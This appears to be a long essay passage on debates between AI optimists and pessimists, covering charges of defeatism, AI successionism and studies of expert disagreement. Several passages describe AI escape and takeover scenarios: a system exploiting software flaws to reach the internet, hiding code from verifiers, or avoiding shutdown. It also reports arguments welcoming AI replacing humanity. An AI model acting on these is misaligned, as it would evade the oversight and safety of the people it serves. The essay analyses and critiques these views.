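A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and one that gave it 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes few resources to measure. The two rival companies both said they wanted a slowdown, but they disagreed about how to measure it. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He argued that laboratories would turn to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. That could make the model a much better hacker while its predictions of text hardly improved.

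Members of Congress had meanwhile made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is much closer to an "FDA for AI" than the voluntary order Trump signed in June.

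The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has a Republican backer, while the other two bills have Democratic sponsors. One Republican's support is a small sign of division in a party whose president had called the whole subject a hoax. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Amodei had proposed, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

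Time may be a bigger obstacle to legislation than party divisions. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January has to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that had happened in December 2026, they would have begun in June 2028, about nine months after Amodei's 6-to-12-month period ends in September 2027.

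## The charges of defeatism and disloyalty to humanity

Jensen Huang's complaint that predictions of catastrophe are hurtful resembles an older charge that AI pessimists are defeatists, who have given up or encourage other people to. Donald Trump's claim that alarm about AI pleased only China is similar to another old charge, that pessimists are disloyal to America or to humanity as a whole. Pessimists also accuse some of the people building AI of disloyalty to humanity.

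### Whether warnings make failure more likely

Making AI safe will take years of difficult work, and people rarely work hard at something they think is hopeless. A student who hears that AI will probably kill everyone by 2035 may skip the doctorate in which she would have solved part of the problem. If enough people react like that, the pessimists will have helped cause the failure they predicted.

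Forecasts sometimes cause what they predict. When depositors hear that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. But forecasts can also prevent what they predict, as when news of the thinning ozone layer led governments to sign a treaty. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" made one reader cry and helped persuade another to work on alignment. If a frightening forecast makes 100 safety researchers miserable enough to give up but persuades 300 other people to start, 200 more people are working on the problem. Critics who call pessimism self-fulfilling need evidence that it drives away more people than it recruits.

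A pessimistic forecast discourages action mainly when it implies that action won't help. Someone who thinks governments could greatly reduce the risk gives the audience a reason to write to their governments, while someone who puts the risk at 50% whatever anyone does gives them a reason to do nothing. Most people who warn about AI in public also ask for something, such as a six-month pause or outside evaluators, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the outcome was fixed.

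A forecast's effect on morale is usually not evidence of whether the forecast is true. If a doctor says that an operation has a 30% chance of success, and the patient is so upset that he stops eating, the doctor may have chosen her words badly, but 30% could still have been a good estimate. Similarly, someone who thinks a p(doom) is too high has to argue about AI, unless the forecast itself changes the odds, as a rumour that a bank is failing can. In that case, the forecaster should include the effect in the number.

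### Whether warnings drive away talent and money

In 2016 Robert Atkinson of ITIF complained that frightening talk about AI would reduce support for research. Many critics of the AI industry believe that such talk increases support. In 2023 a Nature editorial argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations and so encourages investment in AI companies.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues assessed the editorial's claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures and the like) nearly octupled to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and alarmed other people. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter,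 so he has an interest in the answer. The reasoning still seems sound, and it also counts against Atkinson, because investment rose sharply during a year of prominent warnings. It might have risen faster without them, but that is equally hard to show.

Fear has brought at least some money and talent into AI. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he was afraid of what Google would do with the technology. He gave it at least $38 million, and OpenAI was worth roughly $730 billion by the time his lawsuit came to trial (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). A pessimist might reasonably regret the fear that led to OpenAI more than any warning that kept people out of the field.

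It also matters whom the warnings drive away. Someone who wants AI to slow down won't mind if an investor loses interest in building larger models, and that loss may be useful if the danger is large, though it is a waste if the danger is tiny. The charge is more serious when the warnings scare off people who would have worked on safety or medicine.

### Popper and Deutsch on optimism

A more philosophical version of the charge is that expecting catastrophe denies people's ability to solve problems. Its supporters can appeal to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who thought optimism was a duty and wrote that people should "not … prophesy evil but, rather, … fight for a better world". Pessimists who publish a p(doom) of 90% seem to be prophesying evil, and critics say they neglect the fight for a better world.

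But Popper did not want people to prophesy good either. In *Against What May Be Called the Cynical Interpretation of History*, a lecture he gave in Bavaria in 1991, he called himself an optimist "who cannot and does not make any predictions". He was optimistic about the present because he thought Western countries had the best societies so far, largely because they were so willing to reform themselves. He said of the future only that it was open and that no law of progress existed. "Humanity can be wiped out tomorrow," he said, since thousands of Soviet nuclear bombs remained and some megalomaniac might use them. Past successes gave him hope because they showed that further success was possible.

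Popper's duty is close to the prescriptive optimism that Jason Crawford chose during the pandemic, the decision to work for a good outcome whatever one expects. People violate this duty if they do nothing, whether they expect disaster or expect things to turn out fine. Popper would probably have objected to a p(doom) of 99%, and he would have objected to Huang's 0% for the same reason.

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing and who admires Popper, makes a bolder claim. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that by optimism he means the proposition that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", which reason and science can supply. He thinks only the laws of physics can stop people from gaining knowledge. Applied to AI, his argument would run as follows:

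1. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, that would be an evil, so it would happen because people did not know how to prevent it.
2. No law of physics stops them from finding out.
3. People can therefore learn to build superintelligence safely.

Many AI pessimists could accept all of this. Yudkowsky spent about two decades trying to solve alignment, which suggests he thought a solution could exist. But knowing that a problem is soluble doesn't tell us when it will be solved. Smallpox was soluble in the year 1000, yet it went on killing people for centuries. People eventually solved it because smallpox always left survivors who could keep trying. An alignment solution that would have arrived in 2060 is no use if the catastrophe comes in 2035.

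Deutsch also warns about dangers, and nobody would call him defeatist for it. When Horgan asked what worried him most, he said that people with evil ideologies might get weapons of mass destruction and that there was no plan for protecting everyone else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, combined optimism and fear in the title of a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark (2025) said that AI systems' awareness of their own situation comes from something too complex to explain or predict fully, which he finds "inherently very scary".

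### Where the charge of defeatism fits

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule over people permanently. He said he would have preferred something else, but superintelligence was coming and "we cannot stop at this point", and it would at least be better than everyone dying. By the usual definition, he was predicting an existential catastrophe. He is a much better example of a defeatist than Yudkowsky, because he wasn't asking anybody to prevent the catastrophe and his job was to bring it closer.

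Teslo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. They could be right, since a company that stops alone leaves its rivals to carry on. But the companies could still stop together, or a government could make them. It is defeatist to conclude that stopping is impossible because no company can do it alone.

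Popper had seen the same reasoning at sixteen, when he spent about eight weeks among communists who believed Marx had scientifically proved that socialism must come. If something must come, he recalled, resisting it looks criminal and helping it looks like a duty, even when that involves lying. He left after police shot several of his young companions at a demonstration, when he realised he had never checked the proof. He also remembered that believers blamed opponents of the revolution for the people who died in it, much as Andreessen would later call slowing AI down a form of murder.

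Mowshowitz is a harder case because his view is very bleak. Every plan he knows for living with superintelligence either hands control to the machines or seems to him even worse. But he still wants somebody to come up with a better plan, and he thinks people could choose not to build superintelligence.

### What "humanity" means in the charge of disloyalty

Some critics go further and say that pessimists want AI to be dangerous. In *The death of humanity*, a Fortune commentary, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) argues that most people who warn about AI "need it to be dangerous" because the danger makes them important. As evidence, he says they predicted mass unemployment until late 2023, and that "the same people" switched to predicting extinction when the jobs didn't disappear. But Yudkowsky was already worried about extinction in about 2003, a decade before Messer's story begins. Low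 unemployment counts against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but it doesn't show whether a future superintelligence would be safe.

The investor Peter Thiel made the accusation in religious terms. In lectures in September 2025, he discussed candidates for the Antichrist, the enemy of God who in Christian prophecy deceives the world before it ends. According to *AI ‘optimists’ who are down on us* (Brin, 2025), a very hostile account, the candidates included Yudkowsky, because he supports restrictions on AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because he warns of ways it could go wrong.

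The charge of disloyalty is strongest when made on behalf of people who are ill now. Some arguments for caution rely on the trillions of people who might live in the distant future. A woman with cancer could fairly ask why she should wait longer for a cure to protect people who may never exist, and whether those who ask her to wait care about humanity or only about an abstraction. This is a good objection to anyone who counts only future generations. But extinction would also kill her and everyone she knows, so a case for caution can rest entirely on people alive today.

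The charge usually goes beyond patients, though, and "humanity" changes its meaning on the way. Spelled out, the argument is something like this:

1. A person who is loyal to humanity wants people to live long, good lives.
2. People live longer and better when civilisation grows, so a loyal person wants the fastest growth.
3. Civilisation will grow well only if America leads China in AI.
4. Anyone who would slow American AI is therefore disloyal to humanity.

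Each of the first three steps has some merit. But the meaning of "humanity" shifts from eight billion living people to the size of a civilisation, and then to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The change is easy to miss because what is good for one is usually good for the others. There are exceptions. If automated factories kept expanding after the last person had died, civilisation would still be growing by the measure the founders of e/acc used. If a Chinese laboratory cured cancer, humanity would benefit even though the cure came from a rival of the United States. And if an American company built a misaligned superintelligence, its victims would include Americans. Trump went straight to the last step when he claimed that the "conspiracy" against AI pleased only China.

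Pessimists can make a similar switch between two meanings without saying so. "Existential catastrophe" can mean the death of everyone alive or the loss of a great future that nobody living would have seen. A speaker switches from the first to the second by describing your children dying and then counting trillions of unborn people to show how much is at stake.

### Page, Musk and "speciesist"

People who worry about AI have also been accused of being too loyal to humanity. The best-known example is an argument between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. Page imagined a digital utopia, and Musk thought he was ignoring the risks. Page called him a "speciesist". In debates about animals, the word describes someone who gives a creature's suffering less weight merely because it belongs to another species, and Page applied it to future digital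 minds. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes Musk's reply, "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

Musk has told the story many times, most recently under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, where he said that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk was suing his former partners and had good reason to present himself as humanity's defender. Max Tegmark, who shares Musk's fears about AI, partly supports his account. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Tegmark recalled Page making the milder argument that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

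Musk's own loyalty to humanity soon became less clear. At the trial he said AI had to be kept away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his company xAI was for-profit, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program whose work ends once it has started a computer's operating system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. Page could have written the same post, but it doesn't settle what Musk wants, because a bootloader can succeed without being deleted.

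### The case for a successor

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, has defended Page's side of the argument much more fully. In an interview with Patel, he gave four reasons why digital intelligence or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity:

1. No government or organisation controls the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
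2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises, but the first and last are open to doubt. The lack of a world government did not stop countries from protecting the ozone layer. Superior intelligence gave humans power over other animals, but the cleverest physicists do not run their countries. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that succession to AI will happen, not that it will be good. Sutton accepts this and says the outcome could be good or bad.

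Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming a successor. He thinks understanding intelligence well enough to design it would be a great achievement, comparable to the formation of stars and the beginning of life. He suggests that people could see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Parents don't expect their children to stay like them, and he asks whether anyone would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. He also thinks humanity's record is poor. He told the Wall Street Journal that humans have no sacred right to be the last word in intelligence, and he thinks it would be all right for us to go if we were holding the universe back.

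The serious argument for this view is that if a machine could love, suffer and write music as people do, it would be hard to explain why its life should count for less because it runs on silicon. David Shapiro, a former believer, sets out the case in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) and still calls it compelling because nothing in science requires humans to remain superior to machines. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says the aim of building AI should be a "worthy successor". Landymore quotes him as saying, in cruder words, that opposable thumbs will not remain the seat of all moral value until the end of the universe.

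Patel replied to Sutton that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Parents also try to give their children good values before handing over any power, which sounds a lot like alignment. Children normally inherit the world after their parents die, without killing them. The comparison with parenthood supports a slow succession much better than a sudden one that kills eight billion people.

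The case also depends on what the successor is like. Astral Codex Ten asks whether AI heirs would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals and whether they would care about things like art and curiosity. It would be strange to be proud of a universe of efficient machines that feel nothing. Even if a machine could do everything better than people, that wouldn't show it was conscious.

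Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. That condition limits his view more than his critics usually notice. A takeover that killed people against their will would violate it, however impressive the new rulers were. But the condition is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable, since people can't refuse something that will happen anyway.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the appeal of such views by the comfort they offer. AI risk is painful to think about, and the pain goes away for someone who believes that the replacement of humanity is heroic or inevitable. This may be true of some believers, but a belief held for comfort can still be correct, so Sutton's reasons need an answer.

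It is unclear how many people hold this view. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the Wall Street Journal that they are few but hold influential positions. Not all accelerationists share it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that e/acc, taken seriously, aims to speed up humanity's extinction and replacement by machines. Some of its supporters would accept that aim, but others joined because they wanted cheap energy and cures for disease.

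Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term "AI successionism" hides a larger group, who reject rule by alien machines but want to become something no longer human themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Thiel may belong to this group. When a New York Times columnist asked him in 2025 whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for so long that the columnist remarked on it, then said "Yes" and talked about transforming people into immortal beings. Torres treats this as part of an "antihumanist project" in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). But if everyone freely chose to become immortal, the species might end without anybody dying, so the threat to living people is that a few investors might make that choice for them.

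### The pro-human coalition

Safety advocates have turned Musk's word into the name of a movement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. In March 2026 the institute announced a longer declaration that includes the same two conditions. Its press release, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), described the declaration as the work of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. *Say No To Reckless AI* asks the public to sign it.

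Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. They probably have very different p(doom)s. The declaration unites them by opposing a "race to replace" people, which covers both replacing teachers with chatbots and replacing humanity. A teacher can endorse it without having thought about superintelligence, so we can infer little from her endorsement about how dangerous she thinks superintelligence is.

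The name "pro-human" fits best as an answer to people like Faggella. Used in answer to anyone else, it has the same fault as the manifesto's phrase "against life", because it suggests that anyone who disagrees is against humans. Huang expects AI to improve people's lives, and he may be wrong without being anti-human. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations, uses the slogan "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition.", although nobody elected it to represent humanity. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), part of a public campaign for the declaration, accuses billionaires of treating the world as a laboratory and names two, one of whom is Musk.

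Some AI companies now also face the accusation. In November 2026 Axios reported that rival executives had complained that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, a view critics call "handoverism". Amodei denied supporting it, and Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' remarks suggest otherwise, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. That estimate is Teslo's impression after three weeks in San Francisco, not a survey result.

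Even someone who really does support handing control to AI need not be disloyal to humanity. They may think that people will otherwise use superintelligence to destroy each other, and want a benevolent machine in charge so that people survive. A critic who thinks the machine will turn on us will see the same proposal as a betrayal because they expect a different outcome, even though both care about human survival.

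### Loyalty and the forecast

One way to test whether a dispute is about loyalty is to ask what each person would want if they accepted the other's forecast. Andreessen thinks the idea that AI will kill everyone is a category error. If he became convinced that it was likely, he would presumably want to slow down. Yudkowsky has already changed his mind in this way. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that as a teenager Yudkowsky was "on the side of the machines" and hoped they would fill the stars "with fun and wonder". Faggella might not change his answer, since he could accept that AI would replace humanity and still want it to, provided the replacement was worthy. The disagreement with him is about values, so a better forecast of human survival wouldn't end it.

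For nearly everyone else, whether going faster or slower is in humanity's interest depends on the forecast. Loyalty to living people is a reason to delay if the delay would save more of them than would die because of it, and a reason to go faster if it would save fewer. Neither side can appeal to humanity without making that comparison. A rough answer may be enough, because people often have to act before they can agree on a probability.

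A claim about who should decide depends less on forecasts. The pro-human declaration demands strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence, and Sutton wants change to be voluntary, so both give people some right to refuse. But Sutton and the declaration's supporters would still have to agree on how long to wait for the public's answer. Forecasts matter here, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer safely will count the people who die during the wait, while someone who expects it to kill everyone will see no reason to hurry.

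## What optimists and pessimists disagree about

If most people's views on how fast AI should advance depend on what they expect it to do, then detailed explanations from optimists and pessimists should show that they want similar things but expect different outcomes. The two groups might instead want different things, or hold opinions that help them fit in with the people around them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared the first two possibilities by breaking down the arguments in hundreds of interviews into their premises.

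### Extracting arguments from interviews

The interviews came from Lex Fridman's podcast, on which he talks to researchers, executives and writers for two or three hours at a time. Koçak and colleagues used almost all of the 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, checked their answers against the source and produced the final version.

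The models first summarised each guest's views on AI's risks and effects, leaving out what Fridman said. They then extracted the guest's conclusions from each summary, along with the chain of premises behind each conclusion, including premises the guest had not stated. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, told Fridman that guaranteeing AI safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. This supports the conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety only if nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, so the models added that premise. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one added premise.

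The models also sorted the premises into five types: definitions, facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working through 30 of the summaries by hand and then reading the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains, and both had found arguments that the models missed. After the researchers revised the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same summaries without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can follow an argument. But the students checked the chains against summaries that the same models had written, and they did not check the next step, in which the models decided where two people disagreed.

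For that step, the models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one. Existential risk had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, which made 9,182 pairs after the researchers removed those in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models then checked whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair. If not, the pair counted as a real contradiction.

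By this test, 82% of the opposed pairs about existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. Opposed claims about jobs can both be true because they often address different questions. An optimist may say that AI will create new kinds of work, for example, while a pessimist says that it will hurt truck drivers.

Where two conclusions did clash, the models looked for the premises that conflicted. They also separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the two people settled another one first. The results for existential risk were:

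| Type of premise | Example from the interviews | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Good AIs can be used to stop rogue ones | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 11% | 26% |
| Fact | AI companies train their systems on computers connected to the internet | 39% | 19% |
| Evaluation | It is desirable to move people from worse jobs to better ones | 17% | 11% |
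| Definition | Controlling superintelligence for ever is like building a "perpetual safety machine" | about 5% | about 4% |

Guests stated many facts but disagreed about them only half as often as one would expect if disagreements were spread evenly over the premises. They made few forecasts and disagreed about them more than twice as often as expected. Forecasts and causal claims together made up two-thirds of the root disagreements, and values about a ninth.

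Disagreements about jobs followed a similar pattern, with forecasts alone accounting for nearly half of their roots. By contrast, guests who argued about AI companions also disagreed over what a good human connection is and whether a machine can provide one. However, the researchers had too few conclusions on this topic to be sure that values and definitions mattered more than usual.

Koçak and colleagues then grouped the causal arguments on each side. The pessimists' most common argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The optimists' most common, made by 10, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which fits Matthew Yglesias's view of so-called optimists. Other optimists made an argument that does not depend on slow progress. They said AI need not have the drives that would make it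 dangerous, because people design it, whereas animals evolved.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The arguments of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared as separate guests, show how the method works. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a series of slightly smarter systems. Engineers will first build one as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safer by refining the design over decades. He also expects many organisations to build AI at once, so if some systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. He argued that social animals have an innate desire to dominate, and that nobody has much reason to build that desire into a machine.

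Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He expects that AI systems will keep learning and eventually rewrite their own code, and that some people will want to misuse them. A system that rewrites its code could store parts of itself where people trying to verify what it will do can't reach them. People can recover from mistakes in ordinary computer security, but not from an existential catastrophe.

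The models found seven conflicts between these arguments and classified three as roots:

1. Will AI's abilities grow slowly enough for safeguards to keep up? (a forecast)
2. Could good AIs stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent? (a causal question)
3. People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that record apply when the first failure may be the last? (classified as a question of fact)

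The other four, including whether jet engines or perpetual motion was the right comparison, depended on the first. Neither man thought extinction would be acceptable.

This usefully condenses two long interviews, although the second and third roots look like nearly the same question. In both, the models contrast LeCun's claim with Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance.

The two conclusions may not even contradict each other. LeCun said the risk was manageable, and Yampolskiy said nobody could guarantee permanent safety. Both are true of air travel. But a risk of extinction that is small each year adds up. If it stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is

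1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

LeCun might call a 0.1% annual risk manageable, while Yampolskiy might call it a slow disaster. In that case they would agree about the technology, and their dispute would be over how much risk is tolerable, which is a question of values.

Koçak and colleagues also compared Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. Andreessen told Fridman that nobody can test the claim that AI will destroy humanity, and that the claim contradicts itself because it requires a machine clever enough to end the world but stupid enough to follow a bad instruction blindly. Yudkowsky described how a system might escape step by step, by finding flaws in the software around it, reaching the internet and improving itself on a computer nobody was watching. Yudkowsky considers this a specific mechanism, but someone who shares Andreessen's standard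 could accept that every step is possible and still call the scenario speculation until somebody had observed it.

### Where values could be hiding

People often leave their values unstated because they think everyone shares them. The models classified 42.5% of the evaluations they found as implicit, a higher share than for any other type of premise. The researchers answer that they recovered these unstated values and included them in the analysis. That is a fair reply, but the models could recover only the values that a guest's argument depended on. An argument that catastrophe is unlikely doesn't depend on a premise about how large a chance of catastrophe is worth taking to cure cancer.

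The choice of topic also affects the result. Whether AI will kill everyone is a prediction, so people's reasons for disagreeing about it naturally concern predictions and causes. The researchers would probably have found more conflicts over values if they had paired opposing conclusions about whether to slow AI down, or if Fridman had interviewed more people like Daniel Faggella, who would accept humanity's replacement by a worthy successor.

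The models may also have misclassified some disagreements about values as factual. In the debate about relationships, one disagreement they classified as factual was over whether AI systems are helpful team members, as Mark Zuckerberg imagines, or "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction", as the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls them. Harari is making a claim about what the systems do, but he is also condemning them.

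The largest limitation is that Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public, which may not be their real reasons. A podcast guest with thousands of listeners might say that superintelligence will arrive gradually rather than admit to fearing that friends would laugh at a different view. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and they did not try to judge whether the premises were true.

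### Tools and agents

Surveys let researchers ask many people the same questions, including people who never appear on famous podcasts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Field had found most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge.

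The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", respondents tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that humans could switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

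Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster belongs in the first cluster, and Yudkowsky's scenario of a system that escapes belongs in the second. The beliefs in each cluster support each other, so the clusters could form without loyalty to a group. For example, someone who thinks AI will never have goals has little reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

The clusters also overlapped. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A danger can be exaggerated and still deserve serious work, but neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" accurately describes someone who holds both views.

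Field also asked how well people knew technical terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because those aims help with almost any goal. The idea is central to the pessimists' argument, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

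Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be right, since it is hard to judge an argument one hasn't heard. But worried people also have more reason to read about what worries them. People who can explain what "Mercury in retrograde" means are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence that sceptics of astrology need more education. Another term on Field's list was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Knowing that term may mainly show that someone has spent time among Yudkowsky's readers.

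The survey can't separate these explanations. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and the averages for safety researchers are based on at most about ten people. An experiment could give a clearer answer by teaching the concepts to randomly chosen researchers and later checking whether their risk estimates had changed.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to have the two camps discuss their disagreement at length. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. If the camps disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's reasons, a long conversation should have led them to agree.

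The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks both groups read, argued online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

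| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but it was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. Many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

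Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought AI systems were less likely to develop goals that led to human extinction, expected society to respond better, and thought it would remain hard to kill every human being.

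Over a longer period the two groups nearly agreed. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics were optimistic about this century, but a typical optimist would put the longer-term risk below 30%.

The sceptics started their forecasts from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. For example, many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

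One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this last difference might come from what each side has to explain, rather than from a taste for theory. Sceptics can point out that AI has never caused an extinction, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps. Another reader accepted this but answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The second reader is right about most such arguments, but sceptics also have to choose which history to use, since inventions have rarely changed everything at once and new species have sometimes changed a great deal.

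The institute asked participants to look for "cruxes" (questions whose answers would change their minds) that could be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

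That is disappointing but not hopeless. The sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theory, and AI systems could do much less in 2023 than they can now. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is at least closer to what they asked for than anything they could have seen then.

It is also unclear how much agreement anyone should have expected. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on many subjects whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. People studying AI risk may be no more stubborn than other academics.

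### Optimists who fear extinction

The institute had chosen its participants because they disagreed, but among AI researchers in general, optimism and fear often go together. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these "net optimists" gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who took that risk seriously. Similarly, 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

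Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On one version of the question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but they broadly agreed that work on reducing the risks should be a higher priority.

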